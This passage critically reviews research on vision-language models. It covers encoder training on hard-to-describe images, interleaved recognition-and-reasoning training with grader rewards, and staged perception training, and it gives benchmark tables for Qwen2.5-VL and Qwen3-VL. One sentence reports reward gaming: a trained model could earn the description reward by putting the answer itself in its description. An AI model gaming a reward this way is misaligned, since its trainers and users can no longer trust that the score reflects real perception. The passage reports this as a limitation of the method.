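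Gao and colleagues made 490 images that are hard to describe in words, including distorted 3D letters, colour-blindness tests and text hidden in detailed scenes. Fifteen models from 2024 and 2025 scored almost zero on them, and worked examples barely helped. Gao and colleagues then trained different parts of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on three of the four kinds of image.

| Part trained | Hidden text | 3D letters | Colour-blindness tests |
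|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Language model only | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Vision encoder only | 86.7% | 94.0% | 87.3% |

The argument about lost information is sound, and the table supports the claim that these failures happen in the encoder. But a direct answer depends on the same encoder, so encoder failures aren't a reason to prefer a direct answer to a two-step prompt.

The table is also evidence against the broader claim. After training, the model still encoded each picture once and then answered, and it got about 90% right, so that order doesn't prevent success. Gao and colleagues reply that the improvement didn't carry over to images in other styles. That is a weakness of the training, but they didn't show that an interleaved model would generalise better. They class the unified design of three of the fifteen models as a step towards reasoning within perception, but all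 three scored zero.

Reading a number in a pattern of coloured dots is also almost entirely recognition, so it can't show whether alternating between recognition and reasoning works better than recognising first and then reasoning.

The evidence is better for letting a model look at the picture again. Accuracy on the hidden-text images rose when Gao and colleagues shrank them, so a second look at a different scale can reveal what the first one missed. The model in the Vis2State experiments could also crop a picture and revise its record of what the picture showed, which may have contributed to its gains. But it solved mazes from a written record, so text can preserve at least some spatial layouts.

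### Training both steps into one response

Instructing a 7B model to alternate blocks of recognition and thinking lowered most of its scores, but training can make the format useful. *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* trained a vision-language model with one reward for a right final answer and another if its text-only grader could answer the question from the recognition blocks alone. When the final answer was wrong, the training penalised the recognition tokens less if the blocks were sufficient and more if they were not.

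| Version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Average over nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Original model | 51.9% |
| Instruction to alternate, no training | 49.2% |
| Training, reward for right answers | 57.7% |
| Training, both rewards | 58.9% |
| Training, both rewards and adjusted penalties | 60.5% |

Most of the improvement came from training with a reward for right answers. Rewarding the recognition blocks and adjusting the penalties added another 2.7 points. The benefit was largest, at 4 to 7 points, on tasks that depend on fine visual detail, while scores on two reasoning benchmarks fell slightly. As in Gou and colleagues' training, the model could also earn the reward by putting the answer in its description.

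Zhang and colleagues use their picture-dependence score instead of a grader. In their method, the model writes ten descriptions for each training question, continues only from the six with the highest scores, and is rewarded for all ten according to their scores. The same 7B model then averaged 70.2% on six benchmarks, compared with 68.7% when the six were chosen at random and 69.8% after ordinary training on 16 complete responses. These gains are small, and on two general image benchmarks the model scored higher without the reward for descriptions (65.2%) than with it (63.5%).

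Wu and colleagues trained perception first, then reasoning over text, then reasoning over images. For the perception stage, they kept only questions that Qwen2.5-VL models got wrong from the picture but right from a written caption, to focus the training on failures of recognition. They compared this staged training with merged training, which mixed all the questions together. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks.

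| Model | Before training | Merged | Staged | Staged, reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.7% | 58.3% | 59.8% | 55.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.2% | 64.7% | 65.8% | 64.8% |

Staged training beat merged training by 1.4 and 1.1 points. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it also scored higher on 14 of 15 benchmarks, averaged over three runs, and its reasoning was about 21% shorter. But only the staged runs updated the vision encoder. Gao and colleagues found that training helped only when it included the encoder, at least on their images, so this difference could account for much of the advantage.

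Comparing the orders avoids that problem, because every staged run updated the encoder. Training on text reasoning, then perception, then reasoning over images worked as well as the original order, which also ended with reasoning over images. The reverse order, which ended with perception, did worse. Models may learn to reason about images better once they can perceive them accurately. Alternatively, the last stage may have the strongest effect, which would favour ending with reasoning over images because half of the benchmarks test visual mathematics. But this second explanation can't account for the reverse order lowering the 7B model's average on the perception benchmarks from 77.2% to 74.2%.
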